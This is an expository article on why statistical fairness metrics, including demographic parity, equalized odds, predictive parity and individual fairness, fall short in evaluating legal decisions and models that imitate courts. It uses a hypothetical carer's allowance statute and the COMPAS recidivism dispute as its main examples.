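# Limits of statistical fairness metrics in evaluating machine learning on legal reasoning

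## What group fairness metrics measure and what a legal decision requires

Statistical fairness metrics measure how differently a decision procedure treats groups of people, such as men and women. Some compare how often each group receives a favorable decision, and others compare how often the procedure makes a mistake about each group. Researchers in educational testing developed early versions in the 1960s and 1970s. Computer scientists returned to the idea in the 2010s, when lenders and courts were already relying on computer-generated scores. Researchers now apply the same metrics to the records of human courts and to machine learning models that imitate or assist those courts.

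The quality of a legal decision depends partly on the reasons for it. A judge who reaches the correct result by tossing a coin has still done something wrong, and metrics that only count results will not show it.

### Labels, accuracy and three different jobs

Bex and Prakken (2020), in *The legal prediction industry*, describe how developers usually train and test the models at issue. A developer trains an algorithm on many past cases (the training data), each with its features (the recorded facts) and its outcome, and the algorithm learns relations between the two. The developer then tests it on other past cases (the test data) with the outcomes withheld. The recorded outcome is the label, and the model's answer is the prediction. An accuracy-based audit scores a model by its accuracy, the share of test cases in which the prediction matches the label.

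A program's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline. Bex and Prakken point out that more than 90% of criminal cases decided in court end in conviction, so a program that always answers "guilty" would be right more than 90% of the time without using any information about the cases.

The model's job also matters. Some models predict what a court will do. One that Bex and Prakken discuss gets 70% of US Supreme Court decisions right from information such as the kind of case, the date and the lower court it came from, none of which bears on the merits. This may be adequate for a company deciding whether to sue, because the company gains if the forecasts are slightly better than its own staff's, whatever information they use. Other models estimate a fact that a judge needs, such as the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The label for these models is an event in the world, and a human expert's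 estimate is tested in the same way.

A legal decision requires a judge to settle what the law gives the applicant and explain why. Nobody can check the answer afterwards the way a pathologist checks a diagnosis under the microscope. The labels in a legal dataset are usually the decisions of earlier courts. Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) warn in *When Fairness Isn't Statistical* that error rates are hard to interpret when nobody has established which of those decisions were correct or justifiable. A model with 80% accuracy on such labels agrees with past judges in four out of five cases, but how far that amounts to getting the law right depends on whether the judges got it right.

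### Four metrics from one table

A hypothetical statute grants a carer's allowance to anyone who has an income below a certain limit and lives with the disabled relative they look after. Two groups, A and B, each submit 100 applications. All 200 applicants have incomes below the limit, and 50 in each group live with the relative, so 50 in each group are legally entitled. We generously assume that the labels record entitlement without error. In each group, the model grants the allowance to 40 of the 50 entitled applicants and 10 of the 50 others.

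| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled, granted | 40 | 40 |
| Entitled, refused | 10 | 10 |
| Not entitled, granted | 10 | 10 |
| Not entitled, refused | 40 | 40 |
| Grant rate | 50/100 = 50% | 50/100 = 50% |
| Recall (share of the entitled who get a grant) | 40/50 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |
| False positive rate (share of the others who get a grant) | 10/50 = 20% | 10/50 = 20% |
| Precision (share of grants that are right) | 40/50 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |
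| Accuracy | 80/100 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |

A group fairness metric compares one of these rates across the groups. *Demographic parity* requires equal grant rates, Pr(grant | A) = Pr(grant | B), where Pr(x | y) is the share of y cases in which x holds. This definition doesn't use the label, and Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object to it for that reason in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. A decision maker can pick qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other and still satisfy demographic parity, as long as the grant rates match. If the groups differ in their base rate, here the share of applicants who are entitled, a model that makes no mistakes fails demographic parity.

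"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposes two metrics that depend on the label as well as the prediction. *Equal opportunity* requires equal recall for groups A and B: Pr(grant | entitled, A) = Pr(grant | entitled, B). *Equalized odds* also requires equal false positive rates: Pr(grant | not entitled, A) = Pr(grant | not entitled, B). A model that predicts every label correctly satisfies both.

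*Predictive parity* reverses the condition and starts from the model's decision. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines it for risk scores as requiring positive predictions to be right equally often in each group. Here that means Pr(entitled | grant, A) = Pr(entitled | grant, B). According to *Fairness Metrics* (2020), some authors also want refusals to be right equally often. In the table, 40 of 50 refusals are right in each group, so this stricter version holds as well.

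The carer's allowance model therefore passes every fairness metric. An imperfect model can do this only when the groups have equal base rates, and here both are 50%. An auditor who saw only the table would find no difference between A and B.

### Three models behind the same numbers

Here are three ways of arriving at that table.

A *coin-flip model* works out the right answer under the statute and then reverses it at random in one case in five. Suppose the reversals affect ten entitled and ten unentitled applicants in each group.

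The decisions of a *calendar model* depend on the month of the hearing. Hearings run from September to June, with ten applicants from each group every month, and five of each ten are entitled. From November to April the model applies the statute without error. In September and October it grants every application, and in May and June it refuses every one. Over the year this produces ten wrongful grants and ten wrongful refusals in each group.

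A *phone-company model* checks income correctly, but instead of checking whether the applicant lives with the relative, it checks whether the two use the same mobile phone company. People who live together often share a phone contract, so 40 of the 50 applicants who live with their relative pass this test, as do 10 of the 50 who don't. The model is entirely consistent, since the same file gets the same answer in any month, but it never applies the legislature's condition that the applicant live with the relative.

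No group fairness metric of the kind defined above can distinguish these three models. Each metric depends only on the group, the label and the decision. Each of these has two possible values, which makes eight combinations, and the top of the table gives the count for each. All eight counts are the same for the three models, so any formula that uses only those counts, existing or new, must give the same value for all three.

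Hardt and colleagues call such tests "oblivious" and prove that even the test they propose cannot distinguish between two scenarios that look very different in terms of fairness. In one, the most accurate score relies on a stand-in for group membership, such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, it uses only a feature like wealth, which differs between the groups but directly determines the chance that a borrower repays. The joint distribution of group, label and score is identical in both. Adding the features to the data doesn't distinguish the scenarios either, unless someone interprets the features or makes causal assumptions.

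In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) use the example of admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. After adjustment for department, women's admission rate was slightly higher. Kilbertus and colleagues call a factor like department choice "resolving" if one accepts its influence as non-discriminatory. They prove that even after someone specifies the resolving factors, no criterion that depends only on the joint distribution of the data can determine in general whether group membership also influences the prediction by some other, unaccepted route.

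Defenders of the metrics can fairly reply that, as Chouldechova notes, all of these criteria can be computed separately for cases that share some further fact. Splitting the results by month exposes the calendar model, whose recall is 100% from September to April and zero in May and June. An auditor who has the hearing dates should do this, but would first have to think of the month, and hardly anyone would think of phone companies. Finding a gap also doesn't show whether it is a problem. If the grant rate fell to zero for applicants above the income limit, that would be correct under the statute. To know which gaps matter, one has to read the law and decide which facts it allows to count. Hardt and colleagues wanted to avoid "subjective interpretation" of particular features, which is a sensible aim for a general statistical tool, but such interpretation is a large part of deciding a legal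 case.

An accuracy-based audit also fails to distinguish the three models, since it gives all of them 80%. It checks the outcome of each decision but not the rationale, meaning the rule or reasons that justify it. Higher accuracy would not solve this problem. If sharing a phone company matched sharing a home in 99 families out of 100, the phone-company model would score 99% with the same wrong rule. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021) reports a similar result from experiments in which neural networks averaged around 99% on ordinary test cases but failed to learn some of the legal conditions that defined the right answer.

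### What law requires beyond the table

A decision should rest on legally relevant facts, those that the applicable law allows or requires to affect the outcome. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes two kinds of arbitrariness, following the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman. A decision maker can be arbitrary by being inconsistent, as the coin-flip model is, or by faithfully following a rule that has no good reason behind it, like a coach who picks the running team by the color of their sneakers. The phone-company model is arbitrary in the second way. For governments, this kind of arbitrariness is often a legal matter, because a rule that does not advance the stated policy may violate due process.

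Law also requires reasons, because people need them to contest a decision. Suppose an applicant lives with her mother but is refused because they have different phone contracts. If she is told the reason, she can answer that phone companies have nothing to do with the statute and that she can prove where she lives. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, whom the chapter quotes, argues that institutions demand reasons because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to error. On her view, the fact that human judges are also black boxes, whose written reasons may not describe what moved them, is no argument against requiring reasons.

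Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, argue that a model's track record cannot substitute for a reason. In their example, 80% of the balls in an urn are red. If we know nothing else, it is rational to put the chance of drawing red at 80%. But if we learn that the red balls went in first, the blue ones went on top, and nobody shook the urn, it is no longer rational to give a ball drawn from the top an 80% chance of being red. Judges are always in this position because they know far more about a case than its predicted outcome. The calendar model's grants are right 80% of the time overall, but its November grants are always right and its September grants are right half the time.

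A legal decision must also treat like cases alike. The calendar model gives opposite answers to two applicants with the same income and living arrangements if one has a hearing in April and the other in May. The table does not show this because it does not compare pairs of people. Computer scientists who try to formalize this requirement as individual fairness first need a measure of similarity.

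However, law often gives decision makers some discretion because rules cannot anticipate every case. The same textbook chapter reports on an automated system that assessed sick people for a state-provided caregiver. In the field for foot problems, an assessor recorded none for a person who was an amputee. A human official with discretion could have corrected this immediately.

Where the law allows discretion, outcomes will differ for lawful reasons, and some of those differences will correlate with group membership. Barale and colleagues explain that refugee law is an extreme case because race, religion and nationality are among the grounds on which a person can claim protection. Because persecution varies by religion, equal grant rates across religions would be a strange target. They consider a disparity unfair only when legitimate, legally relevant factors cannot explain it.

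*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) concludes that no single metric or threshold can establish compliance with discrimination law in the European Union, where the top court uses statistics rarely and inconsistently. In one case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could meet a two-year employment requirement, and the court did not consider the women's share considerably smaller. Each metric also rests on a moral assumption that isn't explicit in its formula. Using equalized odds, for example, means accepting the recorded labels as a reason for different outcomes, which is a poor assumption if the labels come from biased decisions.

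### What the metrics are good at

The metrics are still useful because they reveal patterns that nobody could see from a single case. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and records of who later defaulted. Among borrowers who would not have defaulted, black borrowers were much less likely than white or Asian borrowers to qualify for a loan when one cutoff applied to everyone. A rejected applicant sees only their own score and a cutoff that seems fair because it is the same for everyone. Finding the difference requires comparing recall across groups. This comparison does not need access to the scoring formula, which matters when the formula is a trade secret.

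Weerts and colleagues stress that algorithmic discrimination is usually invisible to the people it affects. Over a decade, the Dutch childcare benefits system wrongly accused parents of fraud. The tax administration used a risk model in that system that included citizenship as a factor. Parents who requested their files received pages of blacked-out text. Someone in that position is unlikely to suspect discrimination and even less likely to be able to prove it.

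Group statistics can help an individual establish a presumption of discrimination. In 2022 a student in the Netherlands complained that the face recognition check in a university's exam software often failed, apparently because of the student's dark skin. In an interim judgment, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the student's experience, together with published research on unequal error rates in face recognition, was enough for a presumption of indirect discrimination. The university therefore had to prove that it had not broken the law.

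## What makes two cases alike

The calendar model from the carer's allowance example seems unfair because it gives different answers in cases that are alike. But any two applicants differ in many ways, including the month of their hearing, and someone has to decide that the month doesn't matter. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much the principle "treat like cases alike" adds once someone has decided that.

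### An old principle and the charge that it is empty

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, traces the maxim that like cases should be treated alike to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle thought a just distribution gives shares in proportion to merit, so that people with equal merit get equal shares and people with unequal merit get unequal ones. He wrote that everyone agrees shares should follow merit, but that democrats take merit to be free birth, oligarchs wealth, and aristocrats excellence.

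European Union law draws on both halves of Aristotle's formula. The ban on direct discrimination requires employers and others to treat people in comparable situations alike, whatever their sex or ethnic origin. The ban on indirect discrimination can forbid treating different people identically. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a minimum height of 1.70 meters for police applicants, which applies to everyone but excludes a large majority of women.

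The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), called the principle of treating like cases alike a central element of justice but an incomplete one, since any two people are alike in some respects and different in others. Hart thought that when a judge applies a statute, the statute itself largely settles which resemblances matter. For example, a judge applies a law against murder justly by applying it to everyone who has done what it forbids and to no one else.

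Peter Westen, an American law professor, went further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982), arguing that lawyers should give up talk of equality because it is superfluous and causes confusion. To call two people alike, we need a rule about which characteristics matter, and anyone who has that rule already knows how to treat each person. Two carers who both have low incomes and live with their relatives are alike under the statute, and both should get the allowance, but an official can reach that result by applying the statute to each carer without comparing them.

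Steven Burton, in *Comment on "Empty Ideas"*, replied that Westen's method proves too much, because it would show that legal rules are empty too. Erwin Chemerinsky argued in *In Defense of Equality* that Westen had shown only that equality is insufficient by itself. He thought we still need the principle, because no other concept implies that treating people differently matters at all.

Mistakes are a good test of this dispute. Suppose an official wrongly grants the allowance to a woman who lives next door to her disabled mother, and a week later refuses it to a man in exactly the same position. The statute entitles neither of them, so the man has no complaint under the statute itself. He may well feel that he has one anyway, based entirely on the comparison with the woman.

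### Repeating a mistake for the sake of consistency

The obvious answer to the man is that one wrongful payment does not justify another. The same worry applies to models that learn from past decisions. If the labels include the official's mistake, a model scores higher on an accuracy-based audit by repeating it.

Courts in common law countries follow earlier decisions even when they believe those decisions were wrong. In *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, Schauer describes precedent as a system that treats different cases as alike to serve other goals. One such goal is to protect people who relied on earlier decisions, such as a carer who gave up a job because the office had always paid carers in the same position.

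In *Precedent and Fairness*, Adam Perry defends following precedent on grounds of fairness. He assumes that a court is generally as likely to be right today as it was when it decided an earlier, like case. Suppose the law has one correct answer for both cases, and today's court disagrees with the earlier decision. One of the two views is right, and each is equally likely to be. If the court departs from the earlier decision, exactly one of the two litigants gets the correct result. If it follows the earlier decision, there is a 50% chance that both do and a 50% chance that neither does. Today's litigant has the same chance of a correct decision either way, but Perry thinks fairness favors following precedent because only that can treat both litigants alike and correctly.

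Perry's argument is weaker when the later decision maker has a specific reason to trust the new answer more. An official who rereads the statute and sees that "lives with" cannot mean "lives next door to" has such a reason, so the argument gives little support to the man who wants the same mistaken payment.

Sometimes courts decide two like cases differently and neither decision is a mistake. David Strauss (2002) raised the general question in *Must Like Cases Be Treated Alike?*, and Andrei Marmor (2004), in *Should Like Cases be Treated Alike?*, answers that they need not always be. Marmor argues that the principle of treating like cases alike makes a difference only where legal reasons leave the result open, because reasons that settle both cases will produce the same result without it. He imagines an armed robbery for which any sentence between 8 and 12 years would be proportionate. One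 court gives 10 years, and another gives 12 years for a robbery that is identical in all relevant respects. Legal reasons can also leave the result open when a court must choose between values with no common scale, such as economic efficiency and environmental protection, or apply a vague word like "dishonest" to a borderline case.

The robber who got 12 years cannot show that the sentence is too long. Marmor still takes his complaint seriously, because uniform decisions assure people that they have equal standing before the law and give them less reason to suspect prejudice. But he doubts that a duty of consistency is the best safeguard. A prejudiced judge can almost always find some difference between two cases, and Marmor expects published reasons and appeals to work better. He thinks predictability is important for taxes, which people need to plan around, but much less important for the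 exact punishment for robbery. Courts that must repeat the first answer also cannot try another one and compare the effects. Marmor reaches no general conclusion.

An auditor can't infer an error just from a 10-year sentence and a 12-year sentence for the same conduct. But if the 12-year sentences went mostly to one ethnic group, a comparison across groups would raise a strong suspicion of bias, even if each sentence was within the lawful range and a judge could give respectable reasons for it.

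### The principle as a formula

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned the principle into a mathematical condition, now known as individual fairness:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and M is the decision procedure. Mx is the set of chances that M gives x of each possible outcome, for example a 70% chance of a grant and a 30% chance of a refusal. D is the distance between two such sets of chances. When the only outcomes are grant and refusal, the simplest version of D is the difference between the two people's chances of a grant. The distance between the people themselves with respect to the task is d, which runs from 0 for people who are alike in every relevant way to 1 for people who are as different as possible. The formula requires the distance between two people's sets of chances to be no greater than the distance between the people.

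The philosopher Will Fleisher (2021) illustrates this in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* with two college applicants who have similar grades and test scores and went to the same high school. One comes from a less wealthy family, but the measure ignores wealth, so the distance between them is only 0.01. A model gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7. The difference of 0.2 exceeds 0.01, so the model fails.

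The formula can distinguish some models that group fairness metrics cannot. Suppose that, for the carer's allowance, we set the distance between two applicants at 0 if they give the same answers to the statute's two questions (income below the limit, living with the relative) and at 1 otherwise. The calendar model fails because it always grants the allowance to an entitled applicant in April and always refuses it in May. The phone-company model also fails, because it grants the allowance to one entitled applicant and refuses another who differs only in having a separate phone contract. But the coin-flip model passes. It gives every entitled applicant an 80% chance of a grant, and the formula compares only those chances, even though a court could hardly defend refusing an entitled applicant on the ground that she had the same chance as the others.

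Fixed limits cause a different problem. Suppose the income limit is $20,000 and we measure distance by income, counting a gap of $10,000 or more as 1. Applicants with $19,999 and $20,001 are then only 0.0002 apart, but the statute gives the allowance only to the first. The formula would require the chance of a grant to fall gradually over a range of at least $10,000, with a lottery for everyone in between. Johnson and Jordan (2025), in *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, find a similar difficulty in their own formal version of the maxim. They conclude that the maxim decides far more cases than we would want, whereas Westen thought it was empty. According to Fleisher, they argued in an earlier version of their work that it would rule out a minimum driving age.

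We can keep the income limit by setting the distance between anyone below it and anyone above it to 1. But then the measure copies the statute, so Westen's objection applies again.

### Two reasonable measures, opposite verdicts

A statute often doesn't settle how to measure the similarity between two cases. Nora lives full-time with her disabled father. Paul sleeps at his disabled father's house five nights a week, but his registered address is his own flat. They are otherwise identical. A model gives Nora a 0.9 chance of the allowance and Paul a 0.4 chance, so the distance between the decisions is 0.5.

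One way to measure how similar Nora and Paul are is to count the nights each spends with the relative. Nora spends seven nights a week and Paul five, so they are 2/7, or about 0.29, apart. The model's outputs for them differ by 0.5, which is more than 0.29, so by this measure it has treated Paul unfairly. Another way is to compare registered addresses. Nora is registered at her father's address but Paul isn't registered at his relative's, so they are 1 apart and the model passes the test.

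Both measures are defensible. The allowance supports people who provide care, and Paul does that on most nights. But officials can check an address quickly, and nobody has to prove where they slept. The two measures give different results because they reflect two readings of "lives with", and if Paul appealed, the lawyers would probably argue about which reading is right. Fleisher, drawing on Schauer, similarly argues that disputes about precedent are usually about what makes two cases the same.

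Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that finding a measure of similarity is one of the hardest parts of their proposal. They suggest that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organization could propose it, and that it should be public and open to revision. Other researchers have tried to learn a measure from people's judgments about which pairs are similar. Fleisher objects that averaging many people's judgments removes random errors but preserves a prejudice that most of those people share. Comparing cases by computer, for instance by the distance between text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the texts), still requires choosing what counts as similar, because cases with similar wording may not be legally similar.

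### Does individual fairness conflict with group fairness?

Suppose all applicants have low incomes, and 50 of 100 in group A live with their relative, but only 30 of 100 in group B do. A model that applies the statute without error satisfies the formula but fails demographic parity, with grant rates of 50% and 30%. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in grant rates the formula allows is the earthmover distance between the groups, which is the smallest average distance by which people in one group would have to be changed to make that group match the other. Here 20 people in every 100 would have to be changed by a distance of 1, so the limit is 20 percentage points.

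Reuben Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, thinks gaps like this reflect a disagreement about why the groups differ. Many computer scientists have instead taken them to show that individual and group fairness conflict. Binns imagines a college that concludes that adversity lowers one group's scores on the SAT, an admissions test, by an average of 100 points. The college could then adjust the distance so that a score of 1500 from that group counts as similar to 1600 from the other. Dwork and colleagues themselves allow such adjustments. With the adjusted distance, individual fairness supports much the same admissions decisions as demographic parity.

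If the college thinks the gap results from free choices, it can compare raw scores. It can also use a group metric that fits this view, such as equal calibration, which requires predicted chances of success to be equally accurate for both groups but permits unequal admission rates. Individual and group metrics can therefore each accommodate either view of the gap. Eva, in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, finds a close mathematical relationship between Dwork's formula and one group fairness metric.

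Binns argues persuasively that the choice between individual and group fairness isn't the main one. A rejected applicant with 1600 points will still object, but now has to argue that the 100-point adjustment is wrong. A judge usually can't make such an adjustment on personal authority, so the argument becomes about what the law permits.

Binns also points out that individual fairness is less individual than its name suggests. Besides the maxim about like cases, Aristotle held that general statements cannot be right on some matters. An individually fair model still gives the same chances to everyone with the same recorded features, so it could not distinguish the amputee whose assessor recorded no foot problems from a person with healthy feet.

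### Objections to individual fairness as a definition

Fleisher argues that individual fairness cannot be the definition of fairness, although some of its supporters present it that way. His simplest counterexample is a college admissions system that rejects everyone. It treats similar people similarly, but qualified applicants can still complain. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that treating everyone identically always satisfies their condition, and they rely on the decision maker's interest in good decisions to rule out useless systems. A supporter might say that universal rejection is unjust without being unfair, but Fleisher replies that a rejected applicant could aptly call it unfair.

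Fleisher also argues that the definition is circular. One university's model learns from past decisions to favor white applicants, while another's learns to add points for black applicants to make up for unequal access to test preparation. For each model, someone could construct a distance under which it satisfies the formula. We can't choose between the two distances without already knowing which uses of race are fair. Fleisher accepts that the formula may still help to combine many such judgments into one measure and find decisions that conflict with them.

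Another objection is that some values have no common scale. Bridget and Claire have the same grades, and both scored 1300 on the SAT. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. A committee can't choose between them, and it still can't after Claire retakes the test and gets 1320. Fleisher takes this to mean that the two are equally far from the ideal student both before and after the retake. But the retake brought Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances can satisfy all of these conditions.

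This objection is weaker than the others because it treats distance from an ideal as a measure of quality. Dwork and colleagues warn that this interpretation is unclear when a measure combines several attributes. Fleisher suggests ranking people only where a ranking is possible, though this produces weaker constraints. The a fortiori constraint needs only a partial ranking of this kind. It requires that if an earlier case received an outcome, any later case at least as strong for that outcome must receive it too.

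Fleisher would keep individual fairness as one tool among several. A clear violation of it is evidence that something is wrong, and group metrics can reveal biases in a flawed similarity measure.

### What a consistency test needs before it can start

Before computing anything, an auditor has to say which facts are legally relevant, justify each choice from the law, and explain how the facts combine. The auditor also has to mark the questions the law leaves open, since different answers to those aren't necessarily errors. It is best to make these decisions before seeing the results, because otherwise an auditor who wanted to clear the model in Paul's case could choose registered addresses as the relevant fact.

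When lawyers disagree about which facts are relevant, the auditor can run the test under each reading. The result for Paul's case will depend on the reading, and a court or legislature may have to settle which one applies. The calendar model fails whether "lives with" is judged by counting nights or comparing addresses, because neither reading makes the month of the hearing relevant.

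## The COMPAS dispute over unequal error rates

Group fairness metrics don't require a measure of similarity between cases. In 2016 the American news organization ProPublica applied several of these metrics to the COMPAS program, using data on thousands of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Its findings started a long argument about which metric a fair program must satisfy.

### What ProPublica found

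COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the company Northpointe calculated the scores from 137 questions, whose answers came from the defendant or from criminal records. None asked about race, but some asked whether a parent had ever gone to jail and how many of the defendant's friends took drugs. Northpointe kept the exact formula secret. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and courts elsewhere consulted them at sentencing.

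The story begins with two thefts of goods worth about $80 each. Brisha Borden, who is black and was 18, tried to ride off with a friend on a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, shoplifted tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden a score of 8 out of 10 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

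One pair of defendants can't show how often this happens, or why. Age may be part of the reason, since ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a higher score, after adjusting for criminal history, race and sex. ProPublica's main finding was about groups, but other researchers later tested the same data for consistency between individual defendants.

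ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched scores from 2013 and 2014 to public criminal records and counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism. COMPAS classifies scores from 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, and ProPublica combined medium and high into "higher risk".

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
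| Higher risk, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate (share with a new arrest) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 45% | 349/1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 532/1,901 = 28% | 461/966 = 48% |
| Precision | 1,369/2,174 = 63% | 505/854 = 59% |

A positive COMPAS prediction is bad for the person who receives it, unlike a grant of the carer's allowance. The false positive rate was almost twice as high for black defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated low risk, was much higher for white defendants. COMPAS therefore failed equalized odds by a wide margin, and both gaps favored white defendants.

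### The replies

Northpointe answered that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. About 60% of both the black and the white defendants it rated higher risk were arrested again. The company also argued that ProPublica's error rates had no practical use for officials. A false positive rate is calculated only over people who don't reoffend, and a judge deciding on release doesn't yet know who they will be. The judge sees only the score and needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant.

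In its response, ProPublica accepted that equal precision might satisfy judges but asked how defendants would see the scores. COMPAS rated 59% of black defendants higher risk, although only 51% were arrested again, and 35% of white defendants higher risk, although 39% were arrested again.

The response also confuses the two metrics when it describes the 45% figure as the share of higher-risk black defendants whom COMPAS had misclassified. That share is 805 out of 2,174, or 37%, and the figure for white defendants is 41%. The higher-risk label was therefore wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

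The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a sharper attack, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They checked whether black and white defendants in the same risk category had similar rates of new arrests. New arrests occurred among 29% of white and 35% of black defendants rated low risk, 53% and 56% of those rated medium risk, and 73% and 75% of those rated high risk. The researchers concluded that COMPAS showed no racial bias by the standards of educational and psychological testing.

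They also objected that ProPublica had combined medium and high scores. But when they counted only high scores as positive, the false positive rates were 5% for white defendants and 14% for black defendants, so the gap did not depend on ProPublica's choice of cutoff. Their objection to the population ProPublica studied is more serious. Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole, but ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. This criticism applies at least as much to Broward County, which was using the scales on the same people.

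Neither side noticed a mistake in the data. ProPublica's arrest records ended in early 2016, so it could not follow anyone scored after April 1, 2014 for a full two years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) shows that ProPublica dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one, which left 998 extra reoffenders in the data. Without them, the base rates fall to 43% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants. The false positive rates don't change, because they count only people with no new arrest, and the false negative rates barely change. Precision falls to 55% for black defendants and 49% for white defendants. The correction leaves ProPublica's main finding intact and slightly weakens Northpointe's, since the gap in precision grows from about four percentage points to six.

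A new arrest is an imperfect record of a new crime. Suppose COMPAS rates 100 people in each of two groups higher risk, and police later arrest 60 in each. If police catch four in five reoffenders in group A but only two in three in group B, then 75 people in group A reoffended and 90 in group B. Precision is 60% in both groups when measured by arrests, but 75% in group A and 90% in group B when measured by crimes. Flores and colleagues themselves write that racial differences in arrest rates reflect the justice system as well as the defendants, and neither side's metric can separate the justice system's effect from the defendants' behavior.

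### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe were counting the same mistakes. ProPublica divided the 805 black defendants whom COMPAS wrongly rated higher risk by the 1,795 with no new arrest. Northpointe's metric divides them by the 2,174 whom COMPAS rated higher risk. Chouldechova connects the two calculations with an identity that holds in any group:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

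FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision. The identity follows from counting flags in a group of 100 people, of whom 100p will reoffend. The program correctly flags 100p × (1−FNR) people, and for every correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the 100(1−p) people who won't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

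Suppose a program has a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the program flags 300 of them. Since these are 60% of all its flags, it also flags 200 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, for a false positive rate of 0.40. In the second group, the base rate is 0.3, so the program flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and 120 of the 700 others, for a false positive rate of 0.17. A person who doesn't reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, even though the program's precision and false negative rate are the same in both.

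A designer can equalize the false positive rates, but another measure then differs between the groups. Suppose precision stays at 0.6 and the program flags fewer people in the group with the higher base rate, until its false positive rate falls to 0.17, the same as the other group's. The program now misses 74% of the reoffenders in that group, compared with 40% in the other. Or suppose both groups have a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.4. Then 75% of the people flagged in the group with the higher base rate reoffend, compared with 56% in the other, and a judge who knows this has a reason to take race into account when reading the score.

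Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related theorem about scores that estimate a probability. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, 30% reoffend.
- Balance for the negative class: people who don't reoffend have the same average score in each group.
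- Balance for the positive class: people who do reoffend have the same average score in each group.

A score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. It can satisfy them approximately only if one of those conditions nearly holds. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so it would also apply if a better program, or a human who estimates probabilities, replaced COMPAS.

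### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

People often describe these results as a trade-off between two kinds of fairness. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, points out that this description assumes both metrics capture something important, and argues that comparing false positive rates does not measure fairness.

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), object that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group. Suppose a program's risk estimates are exactly right, and a court detains everyone whose risk is above 50%. Group A has 50 people with a 20% risk and 50 with a 60% risk. Group B has 80 people with a 20% risk and 20 with a 60% risk. On average, 60 people in group A won't reoffend, and the court detains 20 of them, a false positive rate of 33%. In group B, it detains 8 of the 72 who won't reoffend, or 11%.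 The false negative rates differ in the opposite direction, 25% against 57%. This is the same pattern as in Broward County, even though the court treats any two people with the same risk identically.

The false positive rate can also fall without making anyone better off. If police arrest another 100 people from group A, each with a 20% risk of reoffending, the group's rate falls from 33% to 14%. Lowering the rate from 33% to group B's 11% by changing the court's decisions would instead mean releasing about 33 of the 50 people with a 60% risk. About 20 of them would reoffend, perhaps against their own neighbors. In *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, an announcement of two talks, Goel warns that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it was meant to protect. He would often prefer to treat people with similar risks similarly, which is a version of individual fairness where only estimated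 risk makes two defendants alike.

The example assumes that the risk estimates are right, which is hard to establish when the formula is secret and tested against arrests. Calibration doesn't prove that they are right either. A program that used only race, giving every black defendant a score of 51% and every white defendant 39%, would be perfectly calibrated on ProPublica's data. Goel considers calibration desirable but not a guarantee of equitable decisions.

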